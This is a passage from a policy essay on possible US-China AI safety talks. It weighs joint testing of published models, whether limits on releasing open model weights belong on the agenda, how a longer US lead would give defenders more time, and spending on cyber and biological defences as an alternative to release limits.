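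**Common tests.** The two governments could give the same tests to the same published model and compare the results. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each side does what it thinks wise regardless of what the other does. Testing would not directly deny terrorists access to anything. But the governments can't agree on a threshold until they agree on how to measure it, and conflicting results on a published model would show which methods differed.

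Staff and money are the weak point. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, CAISI has an annual budget of only $15 million, against almost $90 million for UK AISI. China has stronger powers over its companies but no single body like CAISI, so several ministries would have to agree on who runs the tests. Washington also plans to classify its main hacking benchmark, so it could hardly share it with Beijing. The Asia Society briefing suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks might be the easiest early subject, because neither government wants that knowledge to reach third parties. The two sides could start with harmless stand-ins for weapons questions, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

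### Whether open models belong in the talks

Loke and Casper would begin the talks with open models, because researchers in either country can inspect them and both governments want them to flourish. In The Wire China, they also note that a think tank close to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks, and that in the US, CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models.

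Their first reason is sound for designing tests but weaker for preventing harm, since anyone who can inspect published weights can also misuse them. Testers need the model before release to decide whether a developer should publish it at all, and a Chinese company would be as reluctant to give an unreleased model to CAISI as Anthropic would be to give one to Beijing. Each government would therefore have to test its own companies' models and explain its methods to the other.

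MacCarthy and Schonander would keep release policy off the agenda because they fear Beijing would see it as an attack on its industry. That was a strong reason in July 2026, and Washington's talk of sanctions made it stronger. Since then, though, the Chinese government has drafted export rules that cover model weights, and DeepSeek has published conditions for release. American negotiators could now ask about Chinese proposals instead of bringing their own demands.

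MacCarthy and Schonander would allow release restrictions into the dialogue only after a gradual process of building confidence. On the day their article appeared, MacCarthy published his certification scheme, which would restrict where people could get uncertified models. The two positions are compatible only if certification comes later, or if Washington adopts it without negotiating over it. But a unilateral American rule for foreign models would probably confirm the suspicion that the two men want to avoid.

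McGuire eventually wants an agreement that limits both countries. He thinks China won't accept or obey meaningful limits while it believes it can catch up, so Washington should first tighten chip controls and widen its lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. He writes that Trump's aim in Beijing should be to create the conditions for an agreement "down the road". MacCarthy and Schonander present him as seeking limits from the dialogue, which makes it sound as if he wants them sooner than he does.

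A longer lead would help defenders even without an agreement. If defenders need six months on average and attackers must wait for an open model, the defenders' chance of finishing in time rises from 74 percent with an eight-month lag to 95 percent with an 18-month lag. But a policy like DeepSeek's would become more permissive, because Chinese models would rarely match the leading closed ones and so would seldom reach L3. McGuire's plan also postpones any limit by years, during which Chinese companies would keep publishing models. His claim that an agreement would be impossible to verify is persuasive for secret research and training, but much less so for a promise not to publish a model's weights.

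The R Street Institute opposes formal limits altogether, because a rival could catch up with or overtake American companies while they held back. That is a good argument against limits on training, but it doesn't work well against limits on publication, since a company that kept its weights private could still improve the model and sell access to it. American companies already do this with their best models. Publishing less would also give rivals less to build on.

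All of these authors could accept some technical exchange, and Bessent said in November that he expected an exchange on testing models before release. Few people expect much more. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two countries' experts could still begin joint testing with open models. Release rules could follow once the experts had compared results on a few models. The first rule might be a 90-day delay that each government announced for its own developers.

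### Spending on defence instead

Governments could decide that limits on release are too weak to be worth arguing over, and work on defence instead. Fixing security flaws in a hospital's computers protects it against attackers using DeepSeek's models, Mistral's next release or a stolen copy of Claude Mythos, and Washington can do this without a promise from Beijing. Better defences also protect people against models already in circulation, which limits on future releases can't do.

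Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. This is true of a flaw in widely used software once everyone has installed the fix. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls the argument overstated. According to The Next Web, he told reporters that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Open models may help a software company find flaws faster, but they don't give a small hospital the staff to replace an old scanner that no longer receives updates.

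Defence also can't fully replace delaying a release. If a developer publishes a model on the day it first has a dangerous ability, defenders have no time to prepare. Faster repairs then shorten the average exposure from six months to, say, one. That would prevent many attacks, but a group that was ready on the first day would still have a month.

The case for relying on defences is weakest in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, and people have to be willing to take it. Stockpiles of protective equipment, better ventilation and early detection of outbreaks would reduce deaths from any epidemic, natural or deliberate. Screening by DNA suppliers would stop some attackers before they had a pathogen. These measures would not protect the first people infected, and poorer countries would have the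 least access to them. If a test showed that an unpublished model could guide a beginner through making such a pathogen, better defences would not be enough reason to publish it.
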